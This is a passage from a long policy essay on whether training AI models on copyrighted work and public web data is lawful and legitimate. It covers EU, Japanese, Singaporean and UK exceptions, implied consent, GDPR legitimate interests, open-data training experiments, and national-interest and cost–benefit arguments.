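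*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on IPKat, criticises the court for inferring from short fragments of output that the model contains a copy. It argues that the exception does cover collecting data and training on it, and that the law could tolerate memorised passages as incidental because they are unintended errors. A whole chorus is hard to call incidental, but the objection to the court's inference has some force for a line of a few words, which a model may produce without having stored the song.

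Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the use of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its main copyright claim about training because it could not show that Stability had trained the model in the UK. The High Court still had to decide whether a model trained abroad and then made available in Britain was itself an "infringing copy". In November 2025 it held that the model was not, because Stable Diffusion did not store Getty's photographs and never had.

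Courts in Munich and London seem to disagree about whether a model can be a copy, but they had different evidence. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that American judges will take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract it without much difficulty. Both European rulings fit that test, because anyone could get the lyrics by asking, and nobody showed the same for Getty's photographs. Lemley and Cooper find the result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in such cases, though he had no clients when the article appeared.

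The London case also shows how easily a company can choose which copyright law governs its copying. Copyright is territorial, so a developer that copies and trains in Virginia has to defend the copying under American fair use, not Article 4. Because the machines can be anywhere, a journalist in Budapest may find that her opt-out has no force where the copying happens.

### Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom

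Japan has gone further than the EU. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone use a work to the extent necessary if the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or sentiments the work expresses. The article lists data analysis as an example. Reading a novel is enjoyment in this sense, but computing statistics from it is not. Companies may rely on the article, and it has no opt-out.

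Japan's exception has two limits. The use must not unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner, so a company could not freely copy a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The exception also doesn't cover uses that have enjoyment of the work as a purpose, and in 2024 Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs explained that this includes training a model in order to reproduce the creative expression in particular works. By that reading, a developer needs an illustrator's permission to train an image model on her drawings so that users can generate near-copies, but doesn't need permission to train a general model on a billion pictures.

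Singapore has the most explicit exception, section 244 of its 2021 Copyright Act. It permits copying for "computational data analysis", which the Act defines to include using works as examples to improve a computer program, such as using images to train a program to recognise images. The copier must have lawful access, may use the copies for no other purpose, and may not knowingly copy from a flagrantly pirate site. Rightholders can't opt out, and any contract term excluding the exception is void.

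British law allows mining only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a commercial exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's Article 4, and received about 11,500 responses. Of those who answered through the online form, 88 per cent wanted developers to be required to get a licence in every case, and 3 per cent backed the government's plan. People who respond to consultations are not a random sample. Ministers later gave up their preference for the plan, and by late 2026 Parliament had not changed the law.

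| | Who may copy, and why | Can the rightholder opt out? | Source of the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research and heritage institutions, for science | No | Lawful access |
| EU, Article 4 | Anyone, for any mining | Yes | Lawful access |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Anyone not aiming at enjoyment of the work | No | No express rule |
| Singapore, section 244 | Anyone, for computational analysis | No | Lawful access; no knowing use of flagrant pirate sites |
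| UK | Anyone, for non-commercial research | No | Lawful access |

None of these laws requires the copier to pay. They differ mainly in whether authors can refuse to let their work be copied, and only the EU lets them refuse companies but not universities.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not create a new copyright exception. Article 53 instead requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The AI Accountability Lab has graded the weaknesses of these summaries. REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* quotes the requirement that the policy "identify and respect" opt-outs under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, including through "state of the art technologies".

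The second duty is meant to cover models trained outside the EU as well. According to a recital, an explanatory passage before the articles, any provider selling a model in the EU should comply wherever it trained the model, so that nobody gains an advantage from looser copyright rules elsewhere. Recitals are not binding by themselves, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU can in effect extend its opt-out to training abroad this way. But a company that ignores the duty risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, which gives it a strong reason to apply one policy everywhere.

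The Commission enforces these duties by checking that a company has a suitable policy, but it doesn't examine individual works. A publisher that suspects a company of ignoring its opt-out still has to sue for copyright infringement and prove the copying. Szpunar says rightholders can check the training summary, but the summaries OpenAI and Anthropic have published are too vague to prove copying.

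The Act also bears on what Article 4 means. In 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT appeared, legislators required makers of generative models to respect the opt-outs in Article 4, so they plainly assumed that the article applied to those makers. Critics answer that a product safety law can't widen a copyright exception by assuming that the exception applies. That is formally correct, but the Act still weakens the claim that Europe's legislators never considered training at all.

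### Who was heard, and what the legislators knew

Judges created the fair use doctrine and still decide its limits case by case, hearing only from the parties and whoever files a brief. Under a statute like Article 4, both sides know the rule in advance. Article 4 also has better authority, at least for Europeans. The European Parliament, whose members the Hungarian journalist could write to, passed the directive in March 2019 by 348 votes to 274, and a majority of the national governments then approved it.

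How much the vote justifies depends on what it was about. The Commission's first proposal, in 2016, contained only the research exception. The commercial exception was added during the negotiations, and hardly anyone campaigned over it. Around five million people signed a petition against another article of the directive, which they feared would force platforms to filter uploads, and publishers fought for a new right over online use of their publications. Negotiators settled the final text on 13 February 2019, the day before OpenAI announced GPT-2, its first language model to attract wide attention.

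The legislators knew that companies would mine other people's work for profit, and they gave authors a way to refuse. They did not know that mining could produce a machine that writes articles for the authors' own readers, and nobody asked them to consider it. Allowing mining therefore did not mean they had considered whether to allow this use. Singapore's parliament had more reason to foresee it, since it passed its law a year after GPT-3 and named machine learning in it, but it too acted before chatbots reached the public.

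Singapore has about six million inhabitants, but its parliament has permitted copying of works from the whole world, and foreign authors had no say in the decision. National legislatures do the same with every copyright exception, which hardly matters when a student photocopies a chapter. It matters more when one company can copy a large share of the world's published works in one country and sell the resulting model everywhere. The three-step test gives foreign authors some protection because their governments agreed to it by treaty, but only a government can bring a complaint at the WTO.

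Legislators can also revise a statute once they know more. The EU directive provides for a review from June 2026, and that summer the authorities were collecting evidence for a copyright impact assessment, including a submission from Euroconsumers. If Europe's legislators now keep Article 4 as it is, they will have made a choice that their predecessors could not have made in 2019, after hearing from newspapers, songwriters and AI companies.

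## Does putting something online imply consent to training?

Some people in the industry claim that anyone who publishes an open web page has accepted that machines will copy it. Developers don't need this consent if their copying is fair use or falls under a text and data mining exception. But if the claim is right, they have a licence even in Britain, where no exception covers commercial training. Consent would also make training much more legitimate, because people who agreed to a use have little reason to complain about it.

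Mustafa Suleyman made the best-known version of this claim in June 2024, as chief executive of Microsoft AI. An interviewer at the Aspen Ideas Festival asked him whether AI companies had "effectively stolen the world's IP". He answered that copying open web pages was fair use under "the social contract of that content since the '90s", and loosely described such content as "freeware" (SiliconANGLE, 2024). PetaPixel's *The Head of Microsoft AI Thinks All Content Online is ‘Fair Use’* (2024) accused him of "alarming ignorance of copyright law".

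Suleyman mixed up three grounds for using online content. Fair use needs no permission, but it depends on what the copier does, so copying a page isn't fair use just because the page is public. Freeware is software that its owner has expressly allowed people to use for free, and most website owners have never given that permission. A social contract is an agreement that people make by how they behave, and his argument on this ground was better than his critics acknowledged.

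A search engine has to copy every page it lists, and it can't ask billions of site owners first. Since 1994 a site has been able to turn crawlers away with a robots.txt file. Most sites didn't, and many paid consultants to attract more crawlers. For three decades, then, crawlers have copied open pages unless the site objected, and publishers have built businesses on that rule. AI developers can argue that they only did what search engines had always done. Suleyman also made an exception for sites that explicitly opt out, according to Search Engine Land's *Microsoft AI CEO*.

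But search engines sent publishers traffic in exchange for crawling their sites. Schrepel notes that Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the EU's highest court in the case about the Hungarian dolphin story, describes the web as resting on this bargain. Training a model on an article brings the publisher no readers, so publishers' acceptance of search crawling is poor evidence that they would have agreed to training.

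### When courts infer a licence

Lawyers call permission inferred from conduct an implied licence. In an American case from 1990, the director of a horror film ordered footage of an exploding yoghurt factory from a special effects company. He disliked the footage and paid only half the price, but used it anyway. The company sued him for copyright infringement and lost, because it had given him permission to use the footage by making it at his request and handing it over. It could still claim the unpaid money.

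Google won on the same ground in *Blake A. Field VS Google, Inc* (2006), decided by the US District Court for the District of Nevada. Google's search results included "Cached" links, which opened Google's stored copies of pages. Blake Field, a lawyer and author, wrote 51 pieces in three days in January 2004, registered the copyright in each, and put them on his own website. His robots.txt file allowed all crawlers. He knew that a short tag in a page's code would prevent the "Cached" link, but he left it out. He then sued Google for $2,550,000.

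Judge Robert Jones found that Field had set out to "manufacture a claim". He held that silence can amount to a licence "where the copyright holder knows of the use and encourages it". Field knew what Google would do with his pages and how to prevent it, and Google would still have listed his site if he had used the tag. Google also removed the links as soon as it heard of the lawsuit.

Few people whose pages train a model are in Field's position. He objected only to the copies users opened from the cache, not to the copy Google's crawler made, so the judge did not decide whether publishing an open page licenses the crawl itself. AI developers can make more use of another part of the ruling, where Jones noted that the owners of billions of pages had left the "Cached" links in place. He took this as evidence that they did not regard Google's copy as a substitute for their own pages, but he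 did not say how many of them knew about the tag.

Seven years later Meltwater, which monitored the news for paying clients, tried the same defence in New York. It searched news sites for its clients' keywords and sent them excerpts, including some from Associated Press (AP) stories. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), Meltwater argued that AP had licensed this by not blocking Meltwater's crawler through robots.txt and not requiring the newspapers that carried AP stories to do so. Judge Cote rejected the defence in *AP v. Meltwater*, objecting that such a licence "would reach to every web crawler" (quoted in Techdirt's *Sorry Fair Use, Court Says News Clipping Service Infringes On AP Copyrights*).

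A search engine does not need an implied licence if its copying is fair use, and judges can then look at what it does with the copies. This answers Techdirt's writer, who was alarmed because Meltwater seemed to do what any search engine does. A missing line in robots.txt doesn't distinguish one use from another. AP could not have meant to approve whatever each crawler did afterwards just by leaving them alone.

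*Field* and *Meltwater* are easy to reconcile, because Field knew about one use by one company and welcomed it, while AP had only failed to block copying. Ordinary training on web pages looks much more like *Meltwater*. Neither ruling binds Judge Stein in the case against OpenAI and Microsoft, although Judge Cote, who decided *Meltwater*, sat in the same court.

### Authors must be told first

The EU's Court of Justice has set out what implied consent requires, in a case that two authors, Marc Soulier and Sara Doke, brought over a French law. The 2012 law was meant to revive books published before 2001 that were no longer sold. The authorities listed the titles in a public database, and unless the author or publisher objected within six months, a collecting society could license digital editions.

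In *Soulier and Doke* (2016), the Court accepted that consent can be implicit. The IPKat's *The CJEU decision in Soulier* (2016) quotes its example of an author who puts a work on an open website and so agrees that others may link to it. But the Court wanted strict conditions so that the principle of prior consent would still have some effect. Above all, "every author must actually be informed of the future use of his work" and of how to forbid it.

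France publicised its scheme each spring by announcing in the press and on websites that a new list of titles was coming, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog (2017). The Court thought this insufficient because an author could easily miss the announcements. Authors also had to be able to end the use of their works without formalities, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-301/15* (2016).

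AI developers did much less than France. They told authors nothing before copying, and some still don't name the sites they crawl. The standard requires each author to have been informed, so it would not be enough to argue that every author must have heard of ChatGPT by now. In Europe, the mining exception takes the place of consent where it applies, so *Soulier* does not make training unlawful there. But the ruling does mean that a developer who falls outside the exception, for instance by ignoring an opt-out, can hardly rely on the author's silence.

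### What Szpunar makes of an open website

One reason Szpunar rejected Google's argument that an open website implies consent to chatbots is that blocking their bots can make a site less visible in search. Schrepel quotes his observation that the bots that fetch pages for chatbots are not fundamentally different from those that index them for search, and that Google uses the same ones for both. Blocking them "may affect the display of the website concerned in search engines". Like Company's portals are free to read and funded by advertising, as Rijo reports, so disappearing from search would threaten its income.

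The heading for this passage in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026) refers only to whether publishers consent to the use of their articles to "ground" chatbots, which means retrieving an article to answer a user's question. Szpunar did not discuss consent to training and did not need to, since he thinks the mining exception generally covers training.

His reason applies only partly to training. Since 2023, Google has let sites opt out of Gemini training through a separate robots.txt entry while staying in its search results. A publisher who knows about this entry and does not use it is under less pressure than one who would have to leave search to keep its content out of chatbots. But Google and others had been crawling for years before the entry was introduced, and it applies only to Google.

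Schrepel thinks Szpunar did not follow his own observation far enough. Later in the opinion, Szpunar writes that publishers have a "strong bargaining position" because chatbots need news. Schrepel replies that a publisher that blocks Google may lose most of its readers, while a chatbot that loses one publisher can use another. The European Publishers Council, a lobby group, likewise complains that blocking Google's crawler sends readers to other websites without changing Google's conduct. It also says that blocking leaves the work to publishers, when developers should be seeking licences. The CJEU's summary of Szpunar's opinion says he too would put some of the burden on a chatbot's provider, holding it responsible for infringing answers unless it takes credible and effective measures against them, at least where such answers aren't already part of its business model.

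### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

Philosophers argued about inferred consent long before the web existed, mostly to explain why people must obey governments they never chose. Locke believed that legitimate government rests on consent, yet hardly anyone expressly consents to one. In the *Second Treatise* he argued that anyone who enjoys a part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws while he does so, whether he owns land there, lodges for a week, or is "barely travelling freely on the highway". Suleyman's social contract works the same way, in that a blogger who enjoys the open web's readers and free search listings thereby accepts its customs.

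Locke put a limit on tacit consent that developers tend to leave out. A landowner who has given only tacit consent may end his obligation by selling his land and leaving. When a blogger deletes her site, the copies in training datasets remain.

David Hume attacked the idea that staying in a country implies consent to its government in his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748). Consent can be implied, he wrote, only "where a man imagines, that the matter depends on his choice". A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages can't really choose to leave his country, so his staying doesn't show that he consents. Hume compared this to claiming that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying on board, when he would have to "leap into the ocean, and perish" to leave.

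A defender of training can answer that bloggers, unlike the man carried onto Hume's ship asleep, choose to publish, and that people who want privacy can keep their writing offline. That is a fair answer to the ship analogy, at least for someone who starts a website today as a hobby. It is less convincing for a freelance illustrator, who may get no work if clients can't find her pictures online. It also doesn't answer Hume's first point, because a person can publish voluntarily without imagining that she is choosing anything about AI.

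Silence can still count as consent in some settings. The philosopher A. John Simmons gives the example of a chairman who proposes to move a board meeting and asks if anyone objects. If nobody speaks, the members have agreed. Their silence counts because they have notice of the proposal, a real chance to refuse, and little to lose by refusing.

Suppose that in 2010 a woman posted on a forum for parents of premature babies about her daughter's first weeks in hospital. She could expect search engines to list her post, but she had no notice that a company would train a chatbot on it. Nobody was selling such a thing, and OpenAI did not exist until 2015. She also had no real chance to refuse, because the forum's owner controlled the robots.txt file. The owner could have blocked every crawler, but then other parents searching for help would not have found the forum. Her silence therefore meets none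 of the three conditions for consent.

A developer might reply that the person who wrote the post has consented to training by leaving it up, since she has surely heard about AI by now and could ask the forum to delete it. This argument has some force for copies that crawlers make from now on, but an obvious alternative explanation is that she wants parents to keep reading the post. She may also have lost her password or forgotten that she wrote it.

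The inference of consent is stronger when the material is newer and the publisher is better informed. A software company that posts a manual in 2026 and names the AI crawlers it wants to admit has agreed to training about as clearly as Field agreed to the "Cached" links. The inference is weaker for most of what developers copied before 2023, which is more like the forum post.

### When the law doesn't ask for consent

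The post also describes a child who has never published anything. Her mother's silence can't count as the child's consent, though a publisher's silence might count as consent to the use of its own articles. The mother's silence isn't consent under European data protection law either. The GDPR requires a clear affirmative act, and one of its recitals rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity.

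The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) applied this to web scraping in the draft guidelines it published this year. According to Zyte's *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, the Board does not consider a missing robots.txt file to be an individual's consent to scraping for AI. Zyte, which sells scraping services, agrees, but it objects to the draft's proposal that platforms set privacy signals on their users' behalf. A platform could then block AI crawlers against the wishes of a user who wants her posts to be public. Zyte has a commercial interest here, but it is right that neither a missing signal nor a platform's signal shows what the user wants. Wrongly assuming consent does more harm than wrongly assuming refusal, though, because a person may be unable to get her data out of a model, while a developer loses only one post among billions.

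So developers in Europe mostly rely on another ground in the GDPR, legitimate interests, which doesn't need consent. A company has to pass three steps:

1. *Interest.* It must have a lawful and clearly stated purpose, which can be commercial, such as building a chatbot.
2. *Necessity.* It must need the personal data for that purpose, with no less intrusive way that would work as well.
3. *Balance.* The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. Here it matters what they could reasonably expect.

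People can object afterwards, but the company may carry on if it shows compelling grounds. Sensitive data, such as political opinions or health information like the mother's account of her daughter's treatment, need a further justification.

In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB confirmed that developers can rely on legitimate interest for training, depending on the case. It told regulators to ask where the data came from, what privacy settings applied, and whether people knew their data were online. Public availability is a factor in weighing the developer's interests against people's rights, but the Board did not accept that people expect AI training merely because their data are public. It also said that companies can change the outcome by taking precautions, such as leaving out certain sources or giving people more time to object.

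This assessment is better than the company inventing an agreement, because the legislature has authorised the method, though not the particular use. But the company that wants the data makes the assessment itself before it starts, and a regulator or court checks it later, if at all.

A German court applied the test in May 2025. Meta had announced that from 27 May it would train its models on the public posts of adults who used Facebook and Instagram in the EU. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop it, and on 23 May the court refused. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. Meta was using only public posts, had removed direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers, and had told users in advance how to object or make their posts private.

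Meta's users received notice, unlike the mother on the forum. The court accepted that they could not have expected AI training on posts they wrote before Meta first told them of its plans in mid-2024, but it found in Meta's favour on those posts too. Reasonable expectations are one factor in the balance, and a company's interest can outweigh them. The ruling came after a brief examination in urgent proceedings, so it settles less than a full trial would. It also helps scrapers less than it helped Meta, because a company that copies a stranger's forum has no user accounts through which to notify the people who wrote there.

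In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that would amend the GDPR to state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems. It would also tolerate some sensitive data remaining in training sets despite efforts to remove them. These provisions mostly confirm what the EDPB had already told developers, but the proposal also adds an unconditional right to object, which a company could not override. The European Parliament and the national governments must agree on the text before it changes the law. Even then, the right would be of little use to people who don't know that a developer has their data.

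### Contextual integrity

Both the social contract and much of the case for legitimate interests assume that information is less protected once it is public. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum rejected that assumption in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), arguing that every setting has norms about how information should move, including settings open to anyone. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's rash, but telling the patient's employer would send the same information to the wrong person, on terms the patient never accepted.

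Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. The mother on the forum wrote about her daughter's health to other parents, on the understanding that they would help one another. When a developer copies her post, only the recipient and the terms change. The recipient is now a company, which doesn't offer her advice or sympathy in return and may use the text to build a product it sells. On Nissenbaum's account, this breaks the forum's norms even though anyone could read the post, and it would do so even if the text were in the public domain.

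The best reply is that nobody learns anything about the child, because a model is unlikely to have memorised a single forum post. This reduces the harm a good deal, but it does not remove the first flow, from the forum to the company's dataset, where employees or hackers could read the post. Nissenbaum's theory applies to that flow too. The theory has less to offer a novelist, who would have welcomed more readers and objects that the company used her work without paying.

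Nissenbaum's theory leaves room for new practices, although critics also say that a theory built on existing norms must rule out all of them, even ones people got used to, such as search engines showing forum posts to readers the posters hadn't had in mind. Under her theory, a new practice that breaks the old norms is suspect at first, but it can be justified if it serves the values and purposes of the setting better than the old one did. A hospital that trained a model on the forum to help parents of premature babies, with the forum's agreement, could probably meet that standard. A company that trains a general-purpose chatbot would find it harder, since the chatbot helps those parents only incidentally and the company hasn't asked them what they want from the forum.

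## Can necessity or national interest justify training without permission?

Developers also make three arguments that don't depend on copyright exceptions or consent. They say that nobody could build frontier models without using other people's work, that a country that forbids this will lose to its rivals, and that the public gains more than creators lose. A legislature could accept any of these as a reason to change the law. American judges can give the third some weight because they may consider public benefits under the fourth fair use factor.

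### Could developers build the models another way?

OpenAI made the necessity argument to a House of Lords committee, in evidence published in January 2024. It wrote that copyright covers "virtually every sort of human expression", so it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it's 'impossible' to create ChatGPT without copyrighted content* also quotes OpenAI's view that training only on century-old public domain works might be "an interesting experiment".

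OpenAI's claim about copyright is true, but OpenAI needed to show that it can't do without works whose owners have given no permission. Wikipedia and most open-source software are under copyright, yet anyone may copy them on terms their authors have set.

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained only on public domain and openly licensed text can match those trained on unlicensed text. They collected 8 terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, court decisions, computer code, wikis and old books. Filtering out duplicates and poor text left 1.8 terabytes, more than a third of it US patents. News came to about 0.3 gigabytes. They then trained two models with 7 billion weights each, called Comma, on one and two trillion tokens. They compared these with models of the same size that other developers had trained on the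 same number of tokens of unlicensed text.

| Model | Tokens (trillions) | Academic knowledge (MMLU) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | Coding (HumanEval) | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, open text | 1 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| Llama 1 | 1 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| Comma, open text | 2 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
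| DeepSeekLLM | 2 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

On average, Comma beat both of Meta's Llama models and came close to DeepSeek's. Its lead over Llama comes from coding, where open-source programmers have licensed a great deal of code. Without the two coding tests, Llama 1 leads Comma 59.9 to 58.9 and Llama 2 leads 62.1 to 60.6.

A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the data better, because the researchers trained otherwise identical models on different collections. The model trained on open text averaged 40.8, against 43.7 for one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages. The open-text model did as well on academic questions but clearly worse on everyday situations. Kandpal and colleagues point out that scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials and pages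 about hobbies and sport, which their collection mostly lacks. So the unlicensed web largely adds the writing of amateurs, who are the hardest for a developer to ask for permission and the least likely to be paid.

None of these models was close to the frontier. Even Qwen3 8B, which scored far higher, was a small model. Kandpal and colleagues warn that Qwen3 8B had 18 to 36 times Comma's training budget, so the gap does not measure the value of unlicensed data alone. But there may not be enough open data for a budget that large. Judging by the size of their training mix, the filtered collection holds about 460 billion tokens, and they had to repeat the better sources six times to reach one trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic each report more than 10 trillion tokens of text for their recent models.

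Projects in 2026 have not closed this gap. TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion weights described in *Anchored Decoding* (2026), was trained only on the Common Pile. It performed better than other open models of its size but worse than the larger Comma. In the Netherlands, van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues released about 520 billion tokens, described in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), including 36 billion tokens of Dutch text that no other training collection contains. They left out Wikipedia, which Kandpal and colleagues had included, because its licence requires adaptations to carry the same terms and they thought this might apply to the model too. They also trained their model on additional material that its owners had licensed to them.

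Developers who don't take everything have options besides openly licensed text. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) measured what a model loses if its developer obeys the opt-outs in robots.txt files. It found no significant loss overall, though it tested this only at a scale that a university can afford. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), Norwegian researchers added copyrighted books and newspapers to a training mix with the rightholders' consent. The additions tended to improve the model, although fiction seemed to make it worse.

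OpenAI's claim therefore looks wrong for small models and unproven for the largest. It is most plausible as a claim that a developer can't negotiate with everyone. Sag (2026) argues in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does in music, but not for billions. That is a reason not to require a separate deal for every page, but a developer can still license books and newspapers, whose owners are easy to find.

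Someone who takes or damages property out of real necessity may still have to pay for it. In 1905 the crew of a steamship kept it tied to a dock in Duluth through a violent storm, and the ship battered the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the crew had been right to stay but that the shipowner had to pay for the damage. Leaving would have put the ship at risk, whereas a developer that can't get a work lawfully usually ends up with a somewhat worse product. A developer that calls that product necessary has to show that the public badly needs it, which means relying on one of the other two arguments.

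### Losing to China

In March 2025, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan. It argued that Chinese developers would use copyrighted data regardless of the law, and that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". It also argued that European-style opt-outs would handicap American companies while doing little for creators, whose work China would use anyway. In the same document, OpenAI criticised the Chinese Communist Party for regarding violations of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw".

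The rival named in this argument changes from country to country. OpenAI told the British government that leadership in AI depends on a policy recognising the crucial role of data. Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, warned before the first hearing in the dolphin case that Europe's competitors were moving ahead, and named the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel. If each country relaxes its rules because another has done so, authors can end up with no protection anywhere, even though no legislature intended to remove it.

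The US government has largely adopted OpenAI's position. An executive order of January 2025 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In March 2026 the White House stated in legislative recommendations that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law. It also encouraged Congress to consider collective licensing, without saying when a developer would need a licence.

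The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed with Judge Stein in New York on 1 September, argues that training is fair use and that legal obstacles to it "threaten national security". It says that AI can analyse intelligence and improve weapons, and that foreign adversaries face no such obstacles. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, this appears to be the government's first direct intervention in a case about AI training. Sag calls the filing a huge victory for OpenAI, but notes that the judge is free to ignore it.

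The Department's lawyers also wrote that the view of Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, who had endorsed the market dilution theory, does not warrant deference. Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, calls this a "curt footnote". ROSS, the legal search company, then cited the filing in its own appeal. Thomson Reuters replied that the filing did not support ROSS's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The Third Circuit ruled against ROSS on 29 September, partly because ROSS had copied for ease and not from necessity.

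The Department claims less than OpenAI does. In another footnote, it takes no position on whether a licensing system would be feasible, but says that paid licensing would "at least hamper innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage, whether or not it threatened the industry's existence. A government can decide how much of that disadvantage to accept in order to treat authors fairly.

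Even if OpenAI is right that China will train on every book and article, that access to data will decide the race, and that everyone will be worse off if China wins, that is a reason to let American companies train on newspaper articles without permission, not a reason to let them do it for free. The race also depends on chips, electricity and engineers, and nobody proposes that developers get those for free. Similarly, the pesticide law let a rival use Monsanto's test data to register its product before the two had agreed on a price.

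Under section 1498 of the federal judicial code, the government, or a contractor acting with its consent, can use a copyrighted work without permission, and the owner can claim compensation from the United States. The Department's lawyers ask the court to give weight to national security, but they state in a footnote that they don't contend the government authorised the copying in these cases or that it was for the government's benefit. They therefore don't rely on the one statute under which the government would pay for the copying.

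*Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* argues that developing AI is itself a transformative purpose under fair use, partly because of AI's importance to America's economic standing. But other industries matter to the economy too, and the first fair use factor would do little to limit copying if companies could satisfy it through their economic importance.

The Department's best reply to compulsory payment is that fees would harm competition. It argues that only the largest technology companies could afford them, and that most of the money would go to old media companies because they have published the most. This is a real danger if each developer has to negotiate a price with each archive. The argument is much weaker against a statutory licence, because Congress could make the fee a share of revenue, so a start-up with no sales would owe almost nothing. Such a licence would still leave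 the practical problem, raised by Sag, of dividing the money among billions of works.

Norway has paid to train models in its national interest. Its government asked the National Library to build them in both written forms of Norwegian and in the Sámi languages, and provided money to compensate newspapers for the use of their articles, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*. The first models trained on copyrighted newspapers came out on 10 August 2026 and are free for anyone to use. Mediebedriftene, the newspapers' trade association, puts the compensation at 45 million kroner, a few million dollars, in *Nå skal språkmodell-millionene deles ut!* (2026).

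The Norwegian case was unusually easy. The library had already digitised about 85 per cent of the newspapers ever published in the country, and the publishers were few and well organised. The Norwegian models also don't compete with frontier systems such as ChatGPT. But Norway too feared depending on foreign AI with little knowledge of its languages, and it concluded that it should pay its newspapers.

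### Do the gains outweigh the losses?

The Department of Justice argues that the public benefits of training "far outweigh" any competitive harm to authors. It says that people use language models to write stories, compose songs and edit articles, and that journalists at the New York Times use them too. It also cites an independent writer who used a model and his background as a physics teacher to challenge the Times's reporting on data centres' water use. The Department offers no figure for the benefits or the harm.

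The Department also counts harms and benefits differently. It treats competition from AI-written articles as irrelevant because it considers training a separate use from whatever the model later writes, yet it counts the stories, songs and edited articles that the model later writes or helps people write as benefits. The Department has a legal reason for this, since the Supreme Court has told judges to consider public benefits, and the Department reads the fourth factor as covering only harm from close substitutes. But its argument leaves out most of the losses that matter in judging whether the public gains more than creators lose.

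Supporters of free training also tend to credit it with everything AI might achieve. Project DISCO says that Europe risks losing a 1.2 trillion euro opportunity if the Court of Justice restricts data mining. That figure is the low end of an estimate of what generative AI as a whole could add to Europe's GDP within a decade. Europe would lose all of it only if a stricter rule left Europeans with no generative AI. If developers had to buy licences, Europeans would probably have somewhat more expensive or somewhat worse models.

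The best evidence on creators' losses comes from freelance work. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that after ChatGPT's launch, Upwork freelancers in the most exposed jobs, such as copy-editing, won about 2 per cent fewer contracts and earned about 5 per cent less. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found a larger effect on demand. Within eight months, advertisements for writing and coding jobs on a big freelance platform fell by 21 per cent relative to jobs that need manual skills. Advertisements for image work fell by 17 per cent after image generators appeared. Both studies cover early models, and today's models write and draw much better, so the losses may well have grown.

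In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36 per cent of translators and 26 per cent of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Members who had lost work were probably more likely to respond. Book authors' losses are harder to establish. The writers who sued Meta offered no meaningful evidence of lost sales, and Judge Stein has excluded a study on books from the New York case.

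The clearest evidence that news publishers are losing readers to AI comes from search. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits when the page showed an AI summary, and in 15 per cent when it did not. Publishers lose these readers because a model summarises their articles on the results page, and a licence for training would not bring those readers back.

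Most of this evidence measures the effect of AI rather than the effect of training without permission. A translator who loses commissions to a chatbot would lose just as many if the chatbot had learned from licensed books. Training without permission deprives her of the chance to refuse and any fee she could have charged. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote the training text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. Likewise, the public benefit of unlicensed training is only the difference between the models the public has and those that developers could have built with permission. In the small experiments with open text, that difference was a few points on a test, and nobody has measured it for the most capable models.

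If the benefits of training far outweigh the harm, those who gain could compensate creators and still be better off, just as the landowners who enclosed English villages could have paid the turf-cutters. But much of the gain goes to people who use chatbots for free, and a company can't pay creators out of gains it never receives. This is a reason to pay creators partly from taxes, as Norway did.

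## How far does the comparison with colonial taking hold?

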